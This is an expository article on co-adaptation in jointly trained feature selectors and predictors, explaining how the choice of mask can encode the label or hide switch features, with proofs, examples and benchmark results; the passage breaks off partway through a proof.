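# Co-adaptation between feature selectors and predictors trained together

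## What a selector and a predictor are, and what joint training asks of them

Feature selection in machine learning means finding which inputs a prediction needs. In some models, a selector picks a few input features for each case, and a predictor produces the answer from those features alone. The user sees both the answer and the features. Developers build such models mainly to show people what a prediction is based on. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) lists existing uses, including mapping the important pixels in an image, finding key sentences in a text, and identifying the features behind a single patient's mortality prediction.

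A patient arrives at a hospital with chest pain, and the record holds 200 measurements. A model estimates the risk of death at 30 per cent and shows three lab values as the reason: troponin (a measure of heart injury), creatinine and lactate. A doctor would probably conclude that these three values are strong evidence about this patient and that the other 197 measurements would have changed the estimate little. The doctor would also assume that the model used the values themselves, so that a lab error in one of them would make the estimate suspect. Whether these conclusions are safe depends on how the selector and the predictor learned to work together.

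### The parts and the goal

The selector takes the whole input and chooses which features to keep. It outputs a mask, with one yes or no per feature. The predictor receives the masked input, which contains the kept features and gaps where the others were, and outputs the prediction. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) points out that the masked input is enough to work out the mask exactly.

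Global selection uses one mask for all cases, so a hospital would learn which lab values matter for its patients as a whole. Instance-wise selection, which some papers call local selection, gives each case its own mask. This suits medicine, where the measurements that determine one patient's diagnosis may be irrelevant to another's.

The goal of instance-wise selection has a compact statement. For a case x with label y, find the smallest set of features S for which

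p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

x_S means the values of the features in S. The left-hand side is the probability of each label given only those values, and the right-hand side is the probability given the full record. When the two are equal, the remaining features add nothing to the prediction for this case. In a toy example from Oosterhuis and colleagues, the label is the sum of two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. If we know only that the first coin shows 1, the sum is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so S has to contain both coins, whatever they show.

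Jethani and colleagues note that p can be either the distribution that the data came from or the output of an existing model. In the first case, the reader learns something about the world from S, but in the second, the reader learns about the model, whose output may be inaccurate.

### From the goal to the joint objective

Nobody can solve that equation directly, because thirty features already allow more than a billion subsets and p(y | x_S) is unknown for real data. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes the usual approach, which requires the two distributions to be close rather than equal. Closeness is measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive when they differ. Averaged over the data, the divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S) is the mean of log p(y | x) minus the mean of log p(y | x_S). The choice of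 features affects only the second mean, so minimizing the divergence is equivalent to maximizing the mean of log p(y | x_S). A neural network, the predictor, then replaces the unknown p(y | x_S), and the objective includes a penalty for every feature kept.

The result is the joint objective. In a lightly simplified version of the notation that Jethani and colleagues use, training adjusts selector and predictor together to maximise

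E [ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ R(s) ]

E is an average over the training cases and over masks s, which the selector draws at random with probabilities that depend on x. The masking function m(x, s) keeps the features that the mask selects and replaces the rest with a filler, which can be zero or a special token outside the range of actual feature values. The term log q(y | m(x, s)) is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the predictor q gives to the true label. It is 0 when that probability is one and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. R(s) measures how many features the mask keeps, and λ is the penalty for each.

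When the penalty λ is 0.1 per feature, the objective favours keeping a lab value that raises the probability of the true outcome from 0.80 to 0.90, because the log-likelihood rises by about 0.12. It favours dropping one that raises the probability from 0.85 to 0.90, because the gain is only about 0.06. Without a penalty, the selector could keep every feature, and nobody would learn anything about them. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and adds that the best λ is difficult to find in practice.

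### Two methods for tables and images, and one for text

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which explains an existing model. The user fixes a number k, and L2X selects k features for each case. Its stated aim is to maximise the mutual information between the selected features and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information here equals the average of log p(y | x_S) plus a constant, so L2X maximises the same quantity as in the previous section, but with a hard limit on the number of features instead of a penalty. A predictor network again approximates the unknown distribution. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many explanation methods in one framework, adds that the information-theoretic reading of L2X holds only if the predictor's output equals p(y | x_S).

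The technical difficulty lies in the yes-or-no choice. Gradient training needs to know how the objective changes when the selector's output shifts slightly, and a mask that jumps from no to yes provides no such slope. L2X gets round this with the Concrete relaxation:

1. The selector gives each feature a score, and L2X adds random noise to the scores.
2. A softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights summing to one, puts nearly all the weight on a single feature.
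3. L2X repeats the draw k times and takes, for each feature, the largest of its k weights.
4. It multiplies the input by these weights, so that hidden features reach the predictor as values close to zero.

Every step is smooth, so gradients can flow from the predictor's error back to the selector. Two draws may pick the same feature, so the selector chooses at most k features during training. After training, L2X drops the noise and returns the k features with the highest scores.

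Chen and colleagues tried this on film reviews that averaged 231 words, using L2X to select ten words from each. When they gave the original model only those ten words, its output matched the one it gave for the full review in over 90 per cent of cases. Crowd workers who saw the ten words agreed with the model 84.4 per cent of the time, slightly above the 83.3 per cent that Chen and colleagues cite for people reading whole reviews. This is slightly odd, because ten words cannot hold more evidence than the whole review. The difference may arise because the count leaves out reviews that the workers found neutral. The selector, which had processed the whole review, may also have dropped words that suggested the opposite sentiment.

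A fixed k is awkward when one patient's risk depends on a single value and another's on ten. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary. Its selector gives each feature its own probability, and an independent Bernoulli draw decides whether the feature is kept. The penalty is λ times the number of features kept. Because each entry of the mask is now exactly 0 or 1, the gradient cannot pass through it, so INVASE uses a score-function gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning. Training draws a mask, scores the predictor's result with it, and shifts the selector's probabilities towards masks that scored well. The gradient of the expected score is the average of the score times the gradient of the log-probability of the mask.

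Because such estimates are noisy, INVASE has a third network, the baseline, which predicts from the full input. The difference in loss between the baseline and the predictor scales each update to the selector, as *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) describes. According to Jethani and colleagues, the baseline steadies the gradient without changing the objective for the selector or the predictor. Ellinson and colleagues say INVASE produces good results but is slow to train.

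Text models of this kind are older. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a selector (their "generator") to pick words from a beer review, called the rationale, and a predictor (their "encoder") to produce the rating from those words alone. The training loss is the squared error of the rating, plus one penalty for each selected word and another for each switch between selected and unselected words, so an unbroken phrase is penalized less than the same number of scattered words. As in INVASE, training samples masks and uses a score-function gradient. Although the model never received human-marked rationales, 96.3 per cent of the words it selected for a beer's appearance were in sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance, against 80.6 per cent for an attention model, an older design that weights words by importance. For palate, the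 selector's figure was 80.2 per cent. These are strong results on roughly a thousand annotated reviews, but a word in the right sentence can still carry little information about the rating.

The three methods differ mostly in how they draw masks and obtain gradients. Jethani and colleagues treat L2X and INVASE as the same constrained problem, and Senetaire and colleagues recast L2X, INVASE and the text model as penalised maximum likelihood for a single statistical model. A weakness in the shared objective is therefore likely to affect all three.

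### Why people train the two together

The most obvious reason to train a selector is speed. Methods such as LIME and SHAP explain each case by running the model on many altered copies of the input, which takes thousands of evaluations according to Chen and colleagues. A trained selector needs one forward pass per case. On 10,000 cases, their selector, L2X, was much faster than either method, even counting its training time.

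Speed alone does not require a new predictor, since a selector could be trained against the existing model. But an ordinary model is trained only on complete inputs, so there is little reason to trust its output on a record with 197 blanks. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to methods that keep the original model and blank out features. Developers could instead train a predictor beforehand on randomly masked inputs. That predictor would have to handle every possible subset of features, which Ellinson and colleagues consider a burden because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. A predictor trained alongside the selector can use its capacity for the masks that actually occur.

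For people who want explanations, the main appeal of a selector–predictor model is probably that it makes its prediction from the features it shows. The predictor receives no measurements other than the three lab values, whereas a LIME explanation plays no part in producing the prediction it explains. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) place joint training between models with a transparent architecture and methods that explain a finished black box. Optimising the model and explanation together gives some reason to expect explanations that are true to the model, without restricting the architecture. They also warn that the explaining component can become part of the black box.

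In *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) conclude from their experiments that learning to explain and predict jointly is "often advantageous". They compared LIME with networks that generate a small linear model for each case and use it to make the prediction. When they added noise to the features available for explanation, LIME still reproduced the original model's decisions almost perfectly, so its explanations looked sound even though they relied on very poor features. The jointly trained networks lost accuracy, which users can notice. On clean data, joint training did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it substantially. Error on film reviews fell from 13.2 to 6.9 per cent, and error on handwritten digits stayed at about 0.75 per cent.

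That conclusion only partly applies to selectors. The explanations in these experiments were weights on a given set of features, with no mask. A drop in accuracy was a useful warning that the features were poor, but accuracy may not drop once a selector chooses what the predictor receives.

### Co-adaptation and its other names

*ProtoGate* (Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on feature selection for biomedical tables, defines co-adaptation as a model achieving high accuracy with low-fidelity features, those that are poor evidence for the label. It attributes this to training a selector and a predictor jointly when both can change.

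The goal was defined using p(y | x_S), the true distribution of the label given the kept values, but joint training replaces this with the predictor q, which learns only from the masks that this one selector produces. No term in the objective compares q with the true distribution. If the selector's choices follow a regular pattern, the predictor can fit the pattern, and the selector then scores better by sticking to it, even if the kept values would be useless to any other predictor. Jethani and colleagues report an extreme case in which L2X classified handwritten digits with 96 per cent accuracy from one pixel per image. Similarly, the doctor could see accurate risk figures for patient after patient even though the lab values on the screen account for little of them.

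Researchers use several names for this problem, with slightly different meanings. Jethani and colleagues use "encoding" for cases where the choice of features gives the predictor information about the label that the features' values do not. Ellinson and colleagues call this "information leakage". Oosterhuis and colleagues distinguish "label leakage", in which the mask reveals the label, from "feature leakage", in which it reveals the values of hidden features. Researchers who work on text often use "degeneration" for cases where the selector and predictor have settled on uninformative words. "Co-adaptation" is the broadest of these terms. It covers encoding, but also cases where the predictor overfits to weak features that the selector favoured early in training, even if the mask encodes nothing.

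## How the choice of features can carry the answer

Encoding is possible because the selector receives the whole input before it chooses any features. It can infer the likely label from that input and pass it to the predictor through its choice of features. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to tell bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. The selector shows the patient's height when the full record makes pneumonia likely, and the patient's hair colour when it does not. Neither feature is evidence of pneumonia. But a predictor that outputs "pneumonia" whenever it receives a height and "cold" whenever it receives a hair colour is as accurate as a model that uses every symptom and lab result. It would give the same answer whether the patient was 150 or 190 centimetres tall.

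### How such a code works and how it forms

A model that has settled on a code of this kind handles each case as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole input and computes the most likely class.
2. It keeps a feature that stands for that class and hides the others.
3. The predictor receives one filled position among the gaps and outputs the class that goes with that position, whatever the value there.

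The two-coin example from the previous section shows how much this can save. The label is the sum of two coin flips, so a predictor that relies on the coins' values needs both of them. Oosterhuis and colleagues give a selector that never shows more than one:

| First coin | Second coin | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first coin, showing 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second coin, showing 1 | 1 |
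| 1 | 0 | second coin, showing 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector shows the first coin when the label is 2, the second when it is 1, and neither when it is 0. The predictor is therefore always right, although the selector hides 62.5 per cent of the feature values. The predictor doesn't need the shown coin's value to get the label, but that value and the mask together determine the hidden coin's value.

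Such a code can develop from a small accident in joint training, without anyone programming it. Suppose that, early on, a selector for digit images keeps a certain pixel near the edge slightly more often for sevens than for other digits. The pixel has the same brightness in every image, so its value carries no information. But sevens are overrepresented among the images where the predictor receives this pixel, so the predictor can lower its loss by making "seven" a little more probable when it does. That makes the pixel a better choice for sevens, so the next update pushes the selector to keep it for them even more often.

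Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the same process in terms of probabilities. Suppose a label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability and a pattern T is independent of it, so that P(Y = 1 | T) = 0.5. The predictor receives T only when the selector g picks it, so the relevant probability is P(Y = 1 | T, g). Because the labels influence every update to g, this probability can move away from 0.5 even if the dataset contains no misleading correlation. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work overlooked this difference and treated the selected pieces as an ordinary sample of the data.

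The predictor can use the code only if it can distinguish kept features from hidden ones. A special token for hidden features makes this trivial. Replacing hidden features with a constant such as zero usually works just as well because, as Ellinson and colleagues point out, a continuous measurement almost never exactly equals a given constant. But if an image's background pixels are also exactly zero, a kept background pixel looks the same as a hidden one, so the code has to use nonzero pixels.

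### Ninety-six per cent accuracy from one pixel

The one-pixel result in the previous section comes from an experiment in which Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They tried limits of 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200 pixels per image, and kept the smallest limit that gave accuracy within 5 per cent of that of a model trained on whole images. L2X needed only one pixel per image to classify 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly, against 97.8 per cent for the whole-image model.

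No single pixel contains that much evidence about a digit. A separate predictor, trained on randomly masked images, got only 11.4 per cent right from the same pixels, which is close to chance for ten digits. However, the selector could encode the digit in the position of the pixel it chooses. A choice among 784 positions can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits of information, and identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

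The 96 per cent is a real accuracy on images that the model did not see in training, but it is mostly the selector's accuracy. The selector was a network with three hidden layers that read all 784 pixels, so it could recognise the digit by itself. In this experiment, choosing the limit that gave the shortest explanation with little loss of accuracy meant choosing the setting where the explanation was worthless, even though most developers would probably consider that rule sensible.

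*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar result for VIBI, which, like L2X, trains a selector and a predictor jointly. VIBI's predictor reached 72 per cent when given one pixel from an irrelevant part of the image and zeros everywhere else. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the index of the chosen pixel rather than its value.

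### Why the joint objective prefers the code

One could still regard these results as bad luck in training. Jethani and colleagues prove that they are not, at least under certain conditions. Their Lemma 1 concerns a model with D features and K classes, in which the selector makes a separate yes-or-no draw for each feature and the filler lies outside the range of real values. The lemma has three conditions:

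- The input determines the label, so there is no noise.
- There are no more classes than features (K ≤ D).
- The penalty R grows with every feature kept.

Under these conditions, a selector and predictor that maximise the joint objective keep at most one feature in any case.

The proof assigns each of the K classes its own mask that keeps exactly one of the D features, which is possible because K ≤ D. Since the input determines the class, the selector can compute the class and keep only the feature assigned to it. The predictor can then identify the class from which feature was kept and give the true label a probability of one, so the log-likelihood reaches its maximum of 0.

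Any solution that keeps two or more features in some cases can be improved by switching every case with a non-empty mask to the code and leaving the empty masks alone. The log-likelihood of the switched cases rises to 0 or stays there. Their penalty falls wherever the mask held more than one feature and otherwise stays the same. The argument assumes that both networks are flexible enough to represent the code, which is a mild assumption for modern networks.

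Suppose that twenty well-chosen pixels let a predictor recognise digits from their values with an average log-likelihood of −0.05. With a penalty of 0.1 per pixel, this solution scores −2.05. A perfect code, which identifies each digit by which single pixel is kept, scores −0.1. The code can do slightly better by giving one digit the empty mask, which incurs no penalty. With ten equally common digits, it would then keep an average of 0.9 pixels per image, and the user would see no pixels from images of that digit.

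The lemma does not restrict which feature stands for which class. With 784 pixels and ten digits, there are about 8 × 10²⁸ ways to assign a different pixel to each digit, and they all score the same. Training does not have to find a particular one, so two runs on the same data could end with entirely different pixels.

L2X has no penalty of the kind in the third condition, only a fixed limit k on the number of selected features. Jethani and colleagues argue that its objective still leads to encoding when the user sets k to the smallest number that gives the highest likelihood. They chose k in nearly this way when they tuned it on MNIST.

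### When the input does not settle the label

Patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so the first condition fails in most medical data. The predictor then has to output a probability rather than only a class. A mask can encode that probability just as it can encode a class, as Jethani and colleagues show in their Lemma 3.

The lemma starts from a finite list of probability vectors, which are the answers that the predictor should be able to give. The number of masks that keep at most j features is

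C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, j)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. Let J be the smallest j for which this sum is at least as large as the list. There is then a selector and a predictor that give every case its intended probability vector while keeping no more than J features on average. The mask works as an index into a lookup table, and the predictor needs no feature values.

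The hospital model from the previous section has 200 measurements. Reporting the risk of death in whole percentages takes 101 different answers, and there are 201 masks with at most one feature, so the choice of a single lab value is enough to encode the risk to the nearest percentage point. With exactly three lab values, there are 1,313,400 possible masks. The predictor could therefore look up its estimate of 30 per cent in a table using only the names troponin, creatinine and lactate. It would then give 30 per cent to every patient for whom those three were selected, whatever their values.

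This result is weaker than Lemma 1 because it only establishes that the code exists. Whether the code scores better on the objective depends on how much log-likelihood it loses by rounding and how much it reduces the penalty. For a patient whose true risk is near 30 per cent, rounding to the nearest percentage point lowers the expected log-likelihood by at most about 0.00006. Replacing three lab values with one reduces the penalty by 0.2, at 0.1 per feature. Under those assumptions, a selection based on values seems unlikely to score as well unless a single value is almost as informative as the whole record.

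### Whether an unselected input can affect the prediction

Papers on text models often claim that a selector–predictor model guarantees "certification of exclusion", meaning that an input the selector leaves out cannot have contributed to the prediction. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) repeats the claim, as do Liu and colleagues, although their own analysis shows how a selector can make meaningless patterns predictive. Both credit the claim to *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), which describes a predictor that uses only the words the selector picks.

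If the mask stays fixed, changing a hidden value doesn't change the predictor's output, because the predictor receives the same input as before. In normal use, however, the selector also processes the changed record and may choose a different mask, which can change the output.

The coin example refutes the claim for the model as a whole. When both coins show 1, the model displays only the first coin and predicts 2. If the second coin had shown 0 instead, the model would have displayed the second coin and predicted 1. The hidden coin can therefore change the prediction while the first coin stays the same. The claim fails even more badly in the pneumonia example, because the symptoms and lab results that determine the diagnosis never appear on the screen.

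Puli and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways that information can reach the predictor: through the values of the kept features, and through the selector's choice to keep those features and not others. The guarantee accounts only for the values. Oosterhuis and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the choice adds no further information about the label or the hidden features. The probability of each mask may depend only on the values that the mask keeps. For the hospital model, this would mean that if a patient's troponin, creatinine and lactate stay fixed, changing any of the other 197 measurements does not change the probability that the model shows those three. A selector that reads the whole record has no particular reason to meet this condition. One pair of records that violates it is enough to prove a leak, but proving that there is no leak requires ruling out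 every such pair.

The failure of the guarantee matters to the doctor because a lab error in a measurement that the screen does not show could change the estimate, and checking the three displayed values would not uncover it. Puli and colleagues mention two likely reactions to such a model. Users may conclude that the unselected inputs are irrelevant, or they may be confused when the selection changes for reasons they cannot find in the selected inputs.

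### Which designs are exposed

A mask can carry information about a case only if it varies from case to case. L2X, INVASE and the text model of Lei and colleagues all choose a new mask for each input, so their masks can leak the answer to the predictor. Putting the selector and predictor in one network does not prevent this. TabNet, which combines them for tabular data, showed leakage in an experiment by Oosterhuis and colleagues.

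That experiment used ten features, each 0 or 1, in five pairs. The label was the square of the number of pairs in which both features were 1. Oosterhuis and colleagues knew the whole distribution, so they could compute a close approximation of the lowest error that any leak-free selection can achieve with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE and TabNet all had lower errors than this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with two features, even though the values of two features can determine whether at most two pairs count, which happens when each feature is 0 and they belong to different pairs. At least three pairs remain unknown.

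Other common restrictions also let the selector encode the answer. Fixing the number of features prevents the model from using the count as a signal, but the single pixel that L2X selects can still be in any of 784 positions. Text models often penalise scattered words so that the rationale is an unbroken phrase. A review of 231 words contains 26,796 such phrases, enough to encode about 14.7 bits, and a positive or negative verdict needs only one. Limiting the selector itself would be more effective, since a selector too simple to classify the cases cannot pass on the class, but it would probably also be bad at finding the relevant features.

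Global selection does not have this problem. It uses the same mask for every case, so the mask gives the predictor no information about an individual case. Puli and colleagues use constant selection as their simplest example of an explanation that does not encode. The Lasso, a linear model whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, selects features globally. So do stochastic gates, which switch features on and off at random while a neural network trains. The gates vary during training, but their probabilities do not depend on the case, so the variation is noise.

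A global mask can still be a poor choice. If two lab values are strongly correlated, the Lasso may keep one and drop the other for reasons that have little to do with medicine. A mask shared by all patients may also leave out a measurement that matters a great deal to a few of them. How much worse a single mask performs depends heavily on the data. In the experiment with the five pairs, Oosterhuis and colleagues found a large gap between the best global selection and the best leak-free selection per case. On MNIST digits, they compared their own leak-free selector with the concrete autoencoder, a global method, and the difference was marginal once the methods could use more than thirty pixels. On images of clothing, the difference was considerable, and the global method with ten image patches did not match the leak-free selector with six.

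Avoiding leaks also limits how far a selector can adapt to each case. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that if every combination of feature values can occur, a leak-free selector that keeps exactly one feature must choose it with the same probabilities for every case. In this setting, an explanation that shows each patient the one lab value that matters most for that patient necessarily leaks.

Among models with per-case masks, the risk that the selector encodes the answer in its choice of mask grows with the number of features D and the strength of the penalty λ. A larger D provides more masks for the same number of kept features. With 784 pixels, 785 masks keep at most one pixel and 307,721 keep at most two. A stronger penalty increases the advantage of this code, which needs one feature, over a prediction based on feature values, which may need twenty. It also makes a predictor that relies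 on values lose useful evidence, without weakening the code. People mostly want these models for records with hundreds or thousands of features and explanations short enough to read, and both conditions increase the risk.

### What the optimum permits and what training finds

Lemma 1 describes the best possible solution, but gradient training often stops somewhere else. Ellinson and colleagues prove a related result, that a leaking solution with a better score exists, and caution that training may not reach it, for instance because it settles in a local optimum.

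The leak-free limit experiment contains an example. The label takes only six values (0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25), and the input determines it. With ten features available, the counting argument behind Lemma 1 implies that the choice of a single feature would have been enough to encode the label perfectly. TabNet leaked the label through its selection, but it needed two features to do so.

On MNIST, INVASE ended up further from a one-pixel code. Its accuracy was 93.1 per cent, but Jethani and colleagues observed that it kept a similar set of pixels for every digit, which they attributed to poor optimisation in high dimensions. A plausible explanation is that INVASE makes 784 separate yes-or-no draws for each image and learns from a noisy score. To reach a one-pixel code, it has to learn to reject all but one pixel and to vary that pixel with the digit. L2X with k = 1 selects a single pixel from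 the start, so it only has to learn which pixel to use for each digit.

To test whether the gradient method was responsible, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which trains selector and predictor jointly but uses a less noisy gradient estimate. BASE-X learned a partial code, selecting a few pixels or none for the digits 1 and 7, so that a nearly empty image itself indicated the digit. Its accuracy was 92.8 per cent, slightly below that of INVASE, so accuracy alone did not show how differently the two models selected pixels.

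INVASE's mask is nearly the same for every input, so it can carry less information about the answer than L2X's choice of a single pixel, and its selections may be somewhat better evidence as a result. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and the objective still rewards encoding the answer in the selection. A developer who improves the optimiser, trains for longer or raises the penalty may move the model closer to doing so. Accuracy would stay the same or rise, and the explanations would become shorter, so the developer would probably regard the change as an improvement.

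## Why relevant features are left out

The codes in the previous section rely on features unrelated to the label. A doctor who sees hair colour offered as the reason for a pneumonia diagnosis will probably stop trusting the model. Jointly trained models can also fail in a way that is harder to notice, when the selector shows only relevant features but leaves out the one that determines which of the others matter.

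Jethani and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts death among patients with chest pain. Abnormal troponin indicates a heart injury, so cardiac imaging is the best guide to how severe the disease is. If troponin is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can show the cardiac image when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal, without showing troponin. The predictor can still use the troponin result, because the type of image reveals whether it was abnormal.

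Puli and colleagues point out that such a selection hides from the doctor why the imaging was relevant. If the hospital used the selections to decide which tests to keep, it might stop ordering the troponin test because the model never selects it, even though every prediction depends on the result.

### Features that act as switches

Ellinson and colleagues call a feature like troponin a switch feature, meaning that only the range its value falls in matters. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20 °C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is 20 °C or higher. A temperature of 22 °C has the same effect as one of 30 °C, but somebody who does not know whether it reached 20 °C cannot tell which sales figures to use.

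A switch can also determine the response directly. In a second example, ice cream sells when the temperature is at least 25 °C and not when it is colder, and no other feature affects sales.

Jethani and colleagues use the term "control-flow feature" for a feature that appears only in the branching decisions of a tree-structured process. Puli and colleagues call it "marginal encoding" when an explanation shows the features that a switch points to but leaves out the switch.

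### A benchmark with a known switch

Researchers rarely know which features a real label depends on, so they study this failure on artificial data. The standard benchmark has eleven features, X1 to X11, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label Y is 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 is

P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^U)

U is one of three response functions:

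- A: U = X1 · X2
- B: U = X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4
- C: U = −10 sin(0.2 · X7) + |X8| + X9 + e^(−X10) − 2.4

In three of the datasets, the sign of X11 determines which function applies. Jethani and colleagues label these datasets S1 to S3, and Ellinson and colleagues label them Syn4 to Syn6. (Syn1 to Syn3 use A, B and C on their own, without a switch.)

| Dataset | If X11 < 0 | If X11 ≥ 0 | Relevant features per case |
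|---|---|---|---|
| S1 = Syn4 | A (X1, X2) | B (X3 to X6) | 3 or 5 |
| S2 = Syn5 | A (X1, X2) | C (X7 to X10) | 3 or 5 |
| S3 = Syn6 | B (X3 to X6) | C (X7 to X10) | 5 |

The counts in the last column include X11. Chen and colleagues built an earlier dataset of this kind, in which the switch was drawn from two bell curves centred at −3 and 3. They counted the switch as a true feature in every case, so researchers have expected from the beginning that selectors would find it. The formulas vary slightly between papers. For instance, Oosterhuis and colleagues print a different version of C, so results on S2 and S3 may not be exactly comparable.

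In S1, a small change in X11 can greatly change the probability that the label is 1. Suppose that X1 = 1, X2 = 2 and X3 to X6 are all 0.5. If X11 is −0.1 or −2, function A applies, U is 2 and the probability is 12 per cent. If X11 is 0.1, function B applies, U is −3 and the probability is 95 per cent.

X11 should be shown even when it is negative and the label is generated from X1 and X2. Instance-wise selection aims for a set of features S with p(y | x_S) = p(y | x), and X1 and X2 alone do not meet this condition. Among all cases with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, half follow A, with a probability of 12 per cent, and half follow B, where the probability averages about 56 per cent. The estimate from these two values alone is therefore about 34 per cent, so a model that shows only them and outputs 12 per cent has used other information. A reader who knows the rule could work out the sign of X11 from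 the fact that the model shows X1 and X2, but people usually want an explanation because they do not know the rule.

The selection is also an example of feature leakage, because it breaks the previous section's rule that a mask may depend only on the values it keeps. If X1 and X2 stay fixed while X11 changes from −1 to 1, the mask changes from {X1, X2} to {X3, X4, X5, X6}, although neither group includes X11. A selector that always keeps X11 passes the test on S1, because its choice between the two groups depends only on a value the user can see.

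### Why the penalty removes the switch

Jethani and colleagues prove in their Lemma 2 that the joint objective favours leaving such features out. The lemma assumes that the response is computed as a tree. Each case starts at the root, answers one or more branching questions and arrives at a leaf, where a probability distribution generates the label from that leaf's features. There are two further conditions:

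- No two leaves use the same set of features.
- The penalty grows with every feature kept.

According to the lemma, the preferred solution under these conditions excludes the control-flow features. The leaves' feature sets only have to be distinct, so they can overlap. In one of Jethani and colleagues' illustrations, one leaf needs X1 to X8 and the other needs X4 to X10.

The proof compares two selectors. The first keeps every feature on the path from the root to the leaf, including those in the branching questions, so the predictor can output the true probability. The second keeps only the features of the leaf. Since no two leaves have the same set of features, the mask identifies the leaf, and the predictor can learn which distribution belongs to which mask. It then outputs the same probability, so the log-likelihood is equal. The second selector scores better overall because its penalty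 is lower by λ for each branching feature it leaves out.

On S1, an honest selector keeps X1, X2 and X11 when X11 is negative, and X3 to X6 and X11 otherwise. That is three or five features, or four on average, since both signs are equally likely. If the selector omits X11, it keeps two or four, or three on average. At a penalty of 0.1 per feature, the average penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.3, with no change in accuracy. The reduction is larger in deeper trees. If a case passes through five branches that test different features and reaches a leaf that uses two others, an honest selection has seven features, and one that omits the branching features has two.

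In joint training, the selector therefore gains less from keeping X11, the switch, as it gets better at choosing the other features. Once it correctly selects X1 and X2 for one sign of X11 and X3 to X6 for the other, the predictor can infer the sign from the mask, and the value of X11 adds no information. Selectors that draw masks at random, like INVASE's, will sometimes drop X11 during training, so the predictor can learn to predict without it. After that, keeping X11 only increases the penalty.

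Unlike the one-pixel code, this failure can occur even when the input does not determine the label, and with any number of classes. It is also harder to notice, because every feature the selector keeps on S1 is relevant, so an expert checking whether the displayed features make sense will find nothing wrong with them.

Jethani and colleagues argue that L2X, although it has no penalty, also omits the switch when the user sets k to the smallest number that gives the highest likelihood. For S1, this number is four, because the predictor can do as well as possible with just the features of the leaf. But when X11 is positive, an honest selection needs five features. They tried every k from 1 to 7 and kept the most accurate, which was four for both S1 and S2. Setting k to 5 would leave room for X11, but including it would not raise the likelihood.

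The proof compares only two solutions, so it shows that the honest one is not optimal but not that the other one is. On S1, the lookup-table code from the previous section probably scores better than both. Twelve masks keep at most one of the eleven features, and rounding to the nearest of twelve well-spaced probabilities lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 0.01 at worst. Going from three features on average to at most one reduces the penalty by at least 0.2, which more than makes up for that loss. X11 might well be shown for some cases under this code, but only to stand for a particular probability. Leaving out the switch is therefore a fairly mild form of encoding compared with others that the objective would reward.

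### When the branches use the same features

Lemma 2 depends on the leaves having different sets of features. Suppose a drug's effect depends on dose and weight, but through different formulas for children and adults. Age is then a switch between two leaves that use the same features. A selector that always hid age would send the predictor the same mask for a child and an adult, so the predictor could not determine which formula to use. The ice-cream example is similar, since neither branch uses any feature besides temperature.

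Ellinson and colleagues show that joint training can favour hiding the switch even then. Their Theorem A.1 compares two losses. The intended loss is the average over all cases of

KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) ) + λ|S|

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and |S| is the number of features kept. The predictor in this loss knows the kept values and nothing else. If the selector leaves out age, the prediction has to average over the possible ages. L2X, INVASE and similar methods use a different loss:

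KL( p(y | x) ‖ q(y | z) ) + λ|S|

Here z is the record with a blank in place of every hidden feature. The predictor q can give any meaning to a blank, including "this patient is a child".

The theorem concerns a feature X_i whose values fall into separate ranges, which Ellinson and colleagues call cells. It has two main conditions:

- When all other features are known, the label still depends on X_i.
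- When the cell of X_i is also known, its exact value makes no further difference.

The theorem excludes harmless redundancy, because a feature that merely duplicates others fails the first condition. The label can be a class or a number, and the branches may use any features. Under these conditions, the selector that minimises the training loss differs from the one that minimises the intended loss.

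To prove this, Ellinson and colleagues construct a selector and predictor that score better than the intended pair:

1. They start with the pair that minimises the intended loss. Its selector always keeps X_i. Its predictor can also work on records with blanks by ignoring them, so its training loss equals its intended loss.
2. They pick one cell and change the selector so that it hides X_i whenever the value falls in that cell. All its other choices stay the same.
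3. They change the predictor so that it treats a blank in position i as proof that X_i is in the chosen cell. When the position is filled, it predicts as before.
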